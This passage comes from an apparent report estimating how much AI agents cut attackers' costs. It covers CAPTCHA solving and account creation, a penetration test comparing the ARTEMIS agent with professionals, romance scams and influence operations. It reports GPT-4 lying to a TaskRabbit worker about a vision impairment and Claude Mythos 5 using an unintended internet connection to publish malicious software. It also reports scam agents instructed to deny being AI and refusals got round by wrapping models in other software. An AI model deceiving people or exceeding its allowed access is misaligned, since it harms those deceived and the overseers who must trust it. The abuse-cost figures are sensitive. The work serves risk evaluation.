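Twenty runs are also too few to estimate the cost per solved CAPTCHA for an agent that rarely succeeds. One pass in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so each solved CAPTCHA could cost as little as four attempts or as much as 800. An agent that passes all 20 could have a true rate as low as 86%, but that would barely change its cost per solved CAPTCHA.

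## Calculating break-even volume and savings across a whole operation

An agent that solves CAPTCHAs for less than a human CAPTCHA farm can still be a bad purchase. The savings cover the expense of building it or setting it up only after it has solved enough CAPTCHAs. Solving may also be such a small part of the cost of an account that even a free solver hardly changes the attacker's budget. An evaluator can check both with simple algebra.

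### How many successes repay the set-up cost

Let *F* be the set-up cost, *h* the human cost per success and *a* the agent's cost per success. A total of *N* successes costs *hN* with people and *F* + *aN* with the agent. The two are equal when

N = F / (h − a)

This *N* is the break-even volume, and the agent is cheaper than people only above it. If the agent costs at least as much per success as people do, it never breaks even. Halligan costs $24 per thousand CAPTCHAs and a farm costs $2, so Halligan's owner would lose another $22 with every thousand.

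Motoyama and colleagues worked an example in 2010 from the position of a solving service. The service could pay $10,000 for software that solved a new type of CAPTCHA 30% of the time, or keep paying workers 50 cents per thousand. Running the software costs almost nothing, so *a* is zero:

N = $10,000 / $0.0005 = 20 million successes

At 30% accuracy, 20 million successes take about 67 million attempts.

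The break-even volume depends on who buys the software. A farm paid its workers 50 cents per thousand solutions, while its customers commonly paid $2, so a customer who bought the same software would break even after 5 million successes. One developer offered the researchers a reCaptcha solver for $6,500, but they didn't buy it to see whether it worked. If it did, a customer would have needed 3.25 million successes to recover the price, and a farm would have needed 13 million.

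The solver also has to keep working until it reaches that volume. The whole industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs of all types a day. reCaptcha made up 38% of the tasks that Motoyama and colleagues saw as workers for DeCaptcher and 3.6% of those they saw at Antigate. A program that solved every reCaptcha in the industry would have needed 53 days to reach 20 million at the higher share and about a year and a half at the lower one. A blog reported a working reCaptcha solver on December 15, 2009. By January 24, reCaptcha had changed its images, and nobody updated the solver.

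Heavy use of solving software can lead a website to change its test sooner, because the site can detect the software from a shift in the overall success rate. Some sites kept a replacement test ready. Mr. E, the owner of a solving service, had tried software and told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

Providers still rely on this defence. hCaptcha says it quickly discards or updates any challenge that programs begin to solve more often, though it has an interest in saying so. *COGNITION* changed a test in which visitors pick out an animal so that it also required counting and precise clicking, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to zero. An attacker would have lost any set-up cost not yet recovered.

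*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* argues that general-purpose models weaken the defence. In the formula, these models have a low *F* for each new test but usually a high *a*. A solver that retrains itself, like the one Salman and Bicakci built, could keep both low.

Suppose a solver costs 50 cents per thousand successes to run and a farm charges $2. If each change to the test requires $600 of repairs, the solver's owner needs 400,000 successes between changes to break even. If the solver repairs itself for $30, the owner needs only 20,000. If the farm responds by halving its price to $1, the saving per thousand falls from $1.50 to 50 cents, and the break-even volumes triple to 1.2 million and 60,000.

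### How much of the total one step can save

Now let *C* be the whole cost of one success, such as a working account, when people do the step in question. The step's cost share, *f*, is the fraction of *C* that it accounts for. The step therefore costs *fC* and everything else costs (1 − *f*)*C*. If an agent does the step at *r* times the human price, the new total is

(1 − f)C + rfC = C[1 − f(1 − r)]

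If a step makes up a fraction *f* of an operation's cost, and an agent does it for *r* times the human price, the attacker saves *f*(1 − *r*) of the original cost. Since *r* can't fall below zero, the saving can't exceed *f*. For a step that makes up a fifth of the cost, an agent at half the human price saves 10% and a free one saves 20%. If *r* is above 1, the total cost goes up.

Computer engineers call the same limit Amdahl's law when it applies to time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses it to explain why AI that writes hardware designs much faster may only slightly speed up a project. If writing takes a fifth of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the project would be only 1.25 times faster.

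Rodriguez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cyberattacks. They divided an attack into seven stages and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the skills that hold attackers back most. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. The paper presents the possible cost reductions as a heat map, so an evaluator who wanted a total saving would still have to estimate *f* and *r* for each stage.

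### Opening a US account

Suppose an account needs one US phone verification at 26 cents and one CAPTCHA at 0.2 cents, the usual farm price of $2 per thousand. Together they cost 26.2 cents, and the CAPTCHA accounts for 0.2 / 26.2, or 0.76%, of that.

An agent that solved the CAPTCHA for free would reduce the total to 26 cents per account, a saving of about 0.8%. With $262, the attacker could open 1,007 accounts instead of 1,000. At Halligan's $24 per thousand, *r* is 12 and the total rises by about 8% to 28.4 cents, so $262 would buy only 922 accounts.

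The set-up cost makes the free solver even less worthwhile. It saves $2 per thousand accounts, so if it cost $10,000 to build, the attacker would have to open 5 million accounts to break even. Verifying those accounts by phone would cost $1.3 million.

At 8 cents per verification, the average for Shopify and Grindr, the total cost per account is 8.2 cents. Free solving saves the CAPTCHA's 2.4% share of that total, and solving at $24 per thousand adds 27%. These percentages are about three times as large as before, but the free solver still saves only $2 per thousand accounts.

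CAPTCHAs make up a similar share of the cost at older prices. *Identity Amortization* (2026), which models the cost of running many false identities, uses $140 per thousand phone codes, $5 per thousand email accounts and 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, so CAPTCHAs are just under 0.5% of the total. These prices come from *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a 2014 study of Google accounts sold in bulk. They don't reflect current costs, but they show that the small share isn't peculiar to the Cambridge data.

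A spammer's account has to earn back its total cost. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that each spam email brought in about $0.00001, so an account that cost only a CAPTCHA, at $1 per thousand, had to send 100 messages to break even. At the same revenue, the 26.2-cent account would have to send 26,200, and free CAPTCHA solving would reduce that to 26,000. Motoyama and colleagues acknowledged that the revenue figure came from a single study of a different way of sending spam. The figure is also now very old.

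### What the two prices leave out

A real operation also pays for network addresses, devices, email accounts and the labour of running it all. *Identity Amortization* leaves out network addresses as well, because no comparable price per account was available. If the agent doesn't replace these, including them makes the CAPTCHA's share smaller. Adding 5 cents of these costs per account would reduce the share from 0.76% to 0.64%.

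Some of the missing costs come before the first attempt. Ousat and colleagues found that one widely used test, which silently scores each visitor, depended mainly on whether the browser and account had an established history, and that an attacker could reuse that history many times. If the agent needs such a history and the farm's customer doesn't, an evaluator should include the cost of acquiring it in *F*.

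Account survival can matter much more than the price of solving. If 90% of accounts last long enough to be useful, each useful account costs 29.1 cents with a farm. An AI agent that solved for free would lower that to 28.9 cents if its accounts survived at the same rate. But if only 89% of its accounts survived, each useful account would cost 29.2 cents, slightly more than with the farm. An evaluator would need tens of thousands of accounts to reliably detect a one-percentage-point difference in survival.

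### When a failed CAPTCHA wastes the phone verification

The order of the steps matters because a late failure throws away what the attacker has already spent. Suppose a website asks for the phone code first and ends the registration if the visitor then fails the CAPTCHA. Each failure wastes 26 cents. With a success rate of *p* and a CAPTCHA price of *c* per attempt, an account costs

($0.26 + c) / p

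If a farm charges $2 per thousand answers, right or wrong, and gets 90% right, an account costs 29.1 cents. A free agent with Halligan's success rate of 60.7% would raise the cost by 47%, to 42.8 cents. To match the farm, the free agent would have to succeed 89.3% of the time. If the website allows three attempts before it ends the registration, the agent's accounts cost only about 5% more than the farm's.

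When the CAPTCHA comes before phone verification, as Motoyama and colleagues describe at Google, the agent's CAPTCHA failures waste no phone verifications. Failures at the phone step, however, can waste solved CAPTCHAs. The University of Cambridge team found a provider whose verifications worked 21% of the time. If that provider refunded failures and each new try needed a new CAPTCHA, the attacker would pay for nearly five CAPTCHAs per account, and CAPTCHAs' share of the cost would rise from 0.76% to 3.5%. Without refunds, the attacker would also pay for nearly five verifications, so the share would stay at 0.76%.

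### When one agent replaces several steps

A browser agent can do more than solve the CAPTCHA. Suppose the attacker also pays someone 10 cents per account to fill in the form and write a profile, which brings the total to 36.2 cents. The CAPTCHA is now only 0.55% of the total, but the three tasks together make up 28%. An agent that did all three for 3 cents would reduce the total to 29 cents, a saving of 20%.

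An evaluator who tested only CAPTCHA solving would have put the largest possible saving at 0.55%, so the cost share should cover every step the agent can take over. When the agent replaces several separately priced services, the evaluator can calculate *f*(1 − *r*) for each and add the results. But if one run of the agent does several jobs, any split of its cost between them is a guess, so it is safer to compare the cost of the whole run with the cost of everything it replaces.

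Phone verification still limits the saving. Even if the agent did its three jobs for free, the attacker would pay 26 cents, or 72% of the original total.

### When time or capacity is the limit

On Liu and colleagues' puzzles, people averaged 31 seconds, while models reasoning at length took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle, which is far too long for a real-time attack.

An evaluator can apply Amdahl's law to the registration for delays shorter than the time limit, but only if the steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that real work often overlaps, so adding up the times of separate steps can mislead. An attacker with a hundred registrations open at once may lose nothing if each CAPTCHA takes another 20 seconds.

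Such an attacker is more likely to run short of capacity, and the scarcest input limits how many accounts it can open. Suppose a ticket tout earns $1 from every account opened in the hour before a sale. The tout can buy 1,000 phone verifications, but the farm can solve only 400 CAPTCHAs in that hour. An agent at $24 per thousand could open the other 600 accounts for 28.4 cents each. The tout would make about $430 more, even though the agent raises the average cost of an account.

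If the tout could buy only 400 verifications, the agent would add no accounts. An evaluator therefore has to find out which input runs out first before counting extra solving capacity as uplift.

### Which input decides the result

The table varies the phone cost and the farm's price. It assumes that failures waste nothing, that the agent replaces only the CAPTCHA solving, and that there is enough time and capacity.

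| Phone cost per account | Farm's price per thousand CAPTCHAs | Total cost with free solving | Total cost with solving at $24 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.02 (WhatsApp average) | $2 | −0.2% | +2% |
| $0.26 (US average) | $1 | −0.4% | +9% |
| $0.26 | $2 | −0.8% | +8% |
| $0.26 | $4 | −1.5% | +8% |
| $0.08 (Shopify and Grindr average) | $2 | −2.4% | +27% |
| $0.026 (US average, with one registration in ten checked) | $2 | −7% | +79% |
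| None | $2 | −100% | 12 times as much |

The phone cost per account determines how much a cheap agent can save. At 26 cents per phone verification, raising the farm's price from $1 to $4 per thousand increases the largest possible saving only from 0.4% to 1.5%, while removing the phone check increases it to 100%. The agent's price matters mainly when it is above the farm's. At the same phone cost and a farm price of $2 per thousand, an agent priced at or below the farm changes the total cost by less than 1%.

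An evaluator who takes the phone cost from a price list can easily get it wrong, because websites don't always require a phone number. According to Motoyama and colleagues, Google and other popular sites required one only after some sign of heavy use, such as several registrations from one address. An attacker who stays below that threshold pays only for the CAPTCHA. If a site requires a phone number for one registration in ten, the average phone cost falls to 2.6 cents and the CAPTCHA's share rises to 7%.

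Phone numbers can also become much cheaper. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* found that sellers relied heavily on free internet phone services. According to the study's slides, a new number at one time cost no more than a solved CAPTCHA, so a free solver would have cut the combined cost of the two by at least half. Sellers can no longer get numbers this way.

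## Comparing agents with skilled human labour

A solved CAPTCHA costs an attacker a fraction of a cent, so even a free agent saves very little. An agent could save much more on skilled work. Few people can break into a company's network, a romance scam may take months of conversation, and foreign propaganda needs writers who know the audience's language. If an agent's uplift is small because human labour is cheap, it should be larger where people are expensive, scarce or slow. Security testing, scams and influence operations allow a partial test of this.

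### A penetration test with ten professionals

In a penetration test, the owner of a network lets people attack it to find its weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues ran one at a large research university for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025). Ten security professionals and several AI agents searched the same live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, all starting with an ordinary student's access. The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals and security groups, paid them $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. Six of the ten had already discovered flaws rated high or critical in published software.

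The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. One AI model supervises and hands tasks to other copies, called sub-agents, with up to eight running at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. A more expensive version rotated the supervisor role among five models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

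Each valid finding earned points for its seriousness and for the difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
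| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional | 4 | 4 | 53.0 |
| 9 | Professional | 6 | 5 | 48.0 |
| 10 | Professional | 6 | 6 | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 12 | Professional | 4 | 3 | 26.4 |
| 13 | Professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The more expensive version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and the cheaper one beat five. The software around the model mattered a great deal, since GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last in CyAgent, a research agent. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck at an early stage.

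ARTEMIS made many more false reports than the professionals. Of its 22 reports, 15 were valid, compared with 69 of their 71. It once reported that a machine had accepted a default password, because the server replied with a code that normally means success. But the reply was a redirect to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have noticed at once.

ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggles with graphical pages. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, it found each at least once. It apparently had more trouble working out where to look than carrying out an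 attack.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the results don't show whether ARTEMIS could work undetected. Penetration tests also usually last one to two weeks, whereas this comparison covered ten hours. With so few people and agent runs, a small difference in rank is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

### What a valid finding costs

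The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour in AI model fees, and the version with several models cost $59. Lin and colleagues compare these fees with the average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. To compare the cost per success, we also need to count what the agents and the human testers each found.

The table assumes that ARTEMIS spent money at an even rate over its 16 hours. The last column adds a hypothetical $60 for checking each report, valid or not.

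| Who did the work | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | $590 | 9 | $66 | $139 |
| Average professional at $60 an hour | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | $149 |
| Average professional at the study's $2,000 fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 | $352 |

ARTEMIS costs 25% or 65% less per finding than a professional at $60 an hour if the cost of checking reports is left out. Including that cost shrinks the gap to about 6%, because ARTEMIS's false reports take as long to check as its valid ones. These figures are based on the average professional. At $60 an hour, the top professional cost $5.40 per point of the score, compared with $6.20 for the more expensive version of ARTEMIS.

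These figures leave out the researcher who watched the agents throughout and could stop them, and the cost of building ARTEMIS. An attacker wouldn't have to pay that development cost, because the researchers have published the code.

A US salary is the price of legal work, done with the owner's permission, by someone with American living costs, so it is not a direct measure of what a criminal would charge. A criminal may live where wages are much lower, but may also charge extra for the risk of prison, want a share of the proceeds, or charge only for successful jobs, as the hack-for-hire services did. The client also risks being cheated or exposed. The job is different too, because a tester looks for as many weaknesses as possible, while an intruder may need only one.

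An evaluator can calculate the hourly pay above which ARTEMIS would be cheaper than a person, even without knowing what criminals charge. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings in ten hours. Before the cost of checking findings, someone equally productive would cost as much per finding as the GPT-5 version if paid $21 an hour, and as much as the other version if paid $45. An attacker who can hire such a person for $15 an hour would save no money by using either version.

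The AI costs date from 2025, and the market for vulnerabilities has changed since. *SoK* (2026), a November review of AI in vulnerability research, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), people reported 48,244 in 2025. Severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code also came to light several times more often than before.

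Such an increase suggests that finding a flaw has become much cheaper, but it doesn't give a cost per finding. To calculate one for 2026, an evaluator would need the number of valid new flaws a search produced and its total cost, including failed runs and the time people spent on false reports. The extra findings haven't made attacks noticeably faster so far, as *SoK* found no clear change in the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its use in an attack.

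### AI and human operators in romance scams

Romance-baiting scams take much longer than solving a CAPTCHA but require little formal skill. Scammers message large numbers of strangers, then spend weeks or months befriending those who respond. Once a victim trusts them, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the messaging and befriending. Automating those jobs would probably save less than 87% of the cost, because the managers and specialists presumably earn more and the operation has other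 expenses. For instance, scammers often had to buy an identity for $70 to $100 to register a social media profile.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a polished version of their own draft. Some operations were testing whether one worker could run several AI-assisted chats at once, but nobody described an agent that did all the befriending. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access to a model.

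By the insiders' account, a fully automated operator would have saved these operations nothing at the time. Scammers without AI would also be the wrong baseline for evaluating an agent, because the agent would replace people who already have ChatGPT.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its software added typing errors and delays, and kept it offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

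The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), while the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Comments from two volunteers suggest why, with one calling the agent "a very good listener" and another finding its company almost addictive.

If real victims responded in the same proportions, an agent could cost up to 2.5 times as much per conversation as a person and still cost less per success. But the experiment can't support such a precise ratio. If the four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the agent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of those four complied with the agent, it would arise 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may have affected the result.

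The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and experienced scammers working under threat of punishment might have done better. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas many people ignore a stranger's message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

More recent reports, such as HUMAN Security's claim about bots that hold hundreds of conversations at once, suggest that automation has advanced since the interviews. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes romance scams among its case studies, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers scams and fraud as one of seven areas. Companies' reports about banned accounts can show that scammers use commercial models, but not whether an agent takes more money from victims than a human operator does.

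### When the workers are not free to leave

Many of the workers in scam compounds are victims of trafficking. Gressel and colleagues heard of threats of violence for missed targets and of inflated charges that kept people in debt, including one for "breathing seaside air". We can therefore learn almost nothing from wages about what this labour costs the operator.

The operator still has to pay for recruitment, housing, food, training, guards and protection from local authorities. An evaluator should therefore estimate how much the operation spends per conversation. Suppose it spends $600 a month on each worker, who handles 30 conversations. Each conversation then costs $20 a month, and an agent that costs $15 saves a quarter. If police raids push monthly spending per worker to $900, each conversation costs $30 and the same agent saves half. Gressel and colleagues predict that this kind of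 pressure will make agents more attractive.

Forced labour also complicates the estimate of harm. In the baseline, the operation harms both the people it defrauds and the people it holds captive. An agent that replaced workers could reduce the harm to captives while increasing the harm to those defrauded. The evaluator should report the two separately, because a single total could make an agent that defrauds more people look harmless. Gressel and colleagues warn that automation doesn't immediately end the reliance on coerced workers, so it may not free anyone soon.

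### Writing propaganda, with and without AI

People who write for influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, are usually paid less than hackers, and news reports have revealed what some of them earn. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used such reports, mostly about Russia's Internet Research Agency, to estimate how much AI could save on short social media posts. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across those ranges, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average.

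Musser assumed that a person would review everything the model wrote. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster reviewing is than writing, *m* the model's cost per draft and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. AI then saves money if

(w / (αL) + m) / p < w / L

If a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, each post costs 40 cents. Suppose the same writer can review drafts six times as fast as writing them, and the model costs 1 cent per draft. Each reviewed draft then costs 7.7 cents. With three quarters of the drafts usable, a usable post costs 10.2 cents, about 74% less than one written without the model. If only one draft in five was usable, a usable post would still cost slightly less than 40 cents.

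Over the full range of assumptions, AI became cheaper on average once 25% of drafts were usable. When 75% were usable, it saved about $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The review speeds came from studies of programmers and may not apply to propagandists.

Musser also calculated how much a developer could deter propagandists by closing their accounts. If human writers were the only alternative, the developer would have to catch about 4% of outputs to remove the incentive to use its model. But if propagandists could download a slightly worse model, they would switch to it at a much lower detection rate. In that case, monitoring could cost them at most $740,000 over ten million posts.

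Musser's prices are now out of date. The analysis also used wages as the human baseline, although ready-made comments sold in 2022–2023 for about 5 euro cents each, including the accounts. Such comments may be too generic for a serious campaign, but for a propagandist who would accept them, AI saved much less than Musser's comparison with paid writers suggests.

### Influence campaigns in 2025 and 2026

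Recent campaigns have used AI alongside human staff. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two, including a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operation recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own original research, while the Russian operators used ChatGPT for other jobs, such as making fake leaked documents.

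AI was therefore partly a complement to human labour, meaning that it made that labour more useful. For example, a forged document may be more convincing alongside a research centre with real employees. An evaluator who counted only the writing hours saved would miss this effect. If the operation still needs local staff to look genuine, cheaper text alone won't let it expand very far.

An Iranian influence campaign used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 combined AI-written social media posts with a supposed community of experts. Much of the academic work on its website appeared to be copied from other people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Plagiarism costs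 even less than a language model, so the baseline for measuring AI uplift should include it too.

These cases may not be typical, because a developer can catch only people who use its own models. A large output also doesn't show that a campaign worked. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains in question. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, quoted by LAist about an earlier group of campaigns, considered distribution their main difficulty, which AI didn't solve.

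### Does uplift grow with the price of labour?

The saving per result grows with the price of human labour in three of the four kinds of work that have any cost evidence.

| Result | Cost with people | Cost with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHA | 0.2 cents | At least 2.4 cents with Halligan | None |
| Propaganda post, three quarters of drafts usable | 44 cents | About 14 cents | About 30 cents |
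| Valid security finding, before checks | $87 | $30 to $66 | $21 to $57 |
| Month of scam conversation | Unknown | Higher than with trafficked workers, according to insiders | None in 2024–2025 |

The percentage saved doesn't rise in the same way. It is about 67% for posts and 25% to 65% for security findings, and checking the findings could remove most of that saving. Slow work also isn't always expensive, because scam operations can force people to do it. The four estimates differ so much in method and date that the pattern is only suggestive. Still, a result for CAPTCHAs is weak evidence of what the same agent could save on skilled work.

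### Differences that don't appear in the price

A person and an agent can cost the same and still give an attacker different capabilities. Some of these differences are supported by evidence, others mostly by argument.

An attacker who uses an agent doesn't have to recruit staff. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September report, in which Chinese intelligence replaced "many teams of analysts" with one office and an AI assistant that produced thousands of investigations a month. This is evidence that AI can replace a large staff, but not that its investigations were as good as the analysts'. CyberScoop reports a broader claim from the same document, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. That claim is Anthropic's assessment of the misuse of its own product.

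Agents may also be more willing than people to commit crimes. Two agents refused to take part in the ARTEMIS study, but the same underlying models did not refuse when run through ARTEMIS. In the scam study, a one-sentence instruction made three companies' models deny being AI every time the researchers asked. This is good evidence that software and instructions can overcome refusals. It is less clear how much this helps an attacker, since attackers also overcome human refusals by force or, as in Latin America, by deceiving workers.

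Using commercial models can expose attackers, which partly undercuts the common argument that agents are more secret than human workers because they can't go to the police. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped to expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Scam workers were told to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Attackers could avoid the problem by running a model on their own computers, but they would have to pay for the hardware.

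There is strong evidence that people use AI to work in other languages. Scam workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Spanish, French and other languages. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a network that used it to translate messages from Chinese into English. Neither example includes a comparison with hired translators, so the size of the uplift is unknown. It is probably greatest for small groups that can't afford a native speaker in every country they target.

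Agents don't need sleep, but they don't always work around the clock. In the security test, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours. The scam agent had to go offline at night to seem human. Human operators can also set the schedule. Accounts in OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) used AI to write English comments and Spanish articles, but kept to Chinese office hours. For influence campaigns, the advantage of continuous work is still mostly theoretical.

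Supervision adds to the cost of both human workers and agents. The researchers watched ARTEMIS at all times, partly to protect a working network, which an attacker might not care about. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that by September 2026, people in the attacks Anthropic disrupted were often overseeing the work and doing less of it themselves. This is evidence that attackers need fewer workers, but it doesn't measure how many hours they spend supervising. Supervision may cost more than the models if one person can oversee only two agents, but its cost hardly matters if one person can oversee two hundred.

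The strongest argument for expecting more uplift in skilled work is that an attacker can start another copy of an agent within minutes, whereas training a hacker takes years and a scam compound needs buildings and guards. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled labour has long protected less valuable targets. For example, an attack with a 5% chance of earning $2,000 is worth $100 on average, which is too little to justify paying a specialist $600 but enough to make a $40 agent profitable.

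Zhuo and colleagues argue for this but don't measure it, and ARTEMIS provides only a small test of it. ARTEMIS averaged fewer than three sub-agents at a time on one network, and its operators didn't have to hide. To find out how fast capacity can grow, an evaluator would have to run many copies against defended test networks and record how many valid findings each additional copy adds. If the copies mostly find the same weaknesses, or the defenders block all of them after catching one, a hundred agents may achieve little more than ten would.

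## Testing agents that can pay people for help

An agent with money can hire people, which makes the two complements, but the comparisons so far mostly treat hired people as a substitute for the agent.

Suppose an agent fills in registration forms well but fails most CAPTCHAs. On its own it opens few accounts, but if it can send each CAPTCHA to a solving farm for $2 per thousand, the attacker can fix this weakness for almost nothing. The agent's own solving skill then matters little, and its other skills become more valuable to the attacker. An evaluator who gives the agent no money may report that it gets stuck at a step it could have paid someone to do for a fraction of a cent.

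### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI model hiring a person comes from the testing of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to find out whether it could acquire resources and copy itself without help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker then sent the answer.

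*The TaskRabbit example*, the account published by the evaluators at ARC Evals, shows how much the researchers contributed. They prompted the model to hire someone to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service whose workers solve CAPTCHAs, because registering required solving one. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the results in text.

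The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions. The worker opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, which could not have seen the image either. A researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker for help and, without further prompting, made up the vision impairment.

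The model never logged in. The worker's first answer came 14 minutes after the request and led to a second CAPTCHA, which expired before the model submitted the answer. The researcher stopped there. The attempt cost a little over $31 including a tip, enough to buy about 15,000 answers from a CAPTCHA-solving farm at $2 per thousand.

The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could hire a person and deceive them when questioned, but the researchers supplied the plan, the money and the crucial hint, so it is poor evidence that the model could have found and paid for help by itself. OpenAI did not claim that it could, and reported that the versions tested were ineffective at acquiring resources. The evaluators later tightened their method. In the tests that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) reported, people intervened only to get past a model's refusals, never to help a stuck agent.

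### A stronger model without money

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an account on a public software site. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

The site's CAPTCHA held the model up for a long time. Hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages deal with it, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The model also needed an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for money to pay for a number but failed to get any. Eventually it found a free workaround, opened an account and published malicious software, which the site removed within an hour. The model took about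 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions between starting to look for an email address and publishing the software.

Mythos 5 is a far more capable model than GPT-4 and could look at the images itself, but it lacked the bank card, phone number and working accounts that the researchers had given GPT-4 in 2023. An ordinary customer could have paid the small fee for phone verification. These are only two runs, with different tasks, but they suggest that an agent's access to money can matter more than its skill at puzzles.

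It is also unclear how well the newest models solve those puzzles. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) discusses the Mythos 5 incident alongside unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-themed game, and concludes that "it's hard to know what to believe right now." An evaluator may not need to settle the question if the agent can pay a farm to solve the puzzles.

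### Spam software that pays for solving

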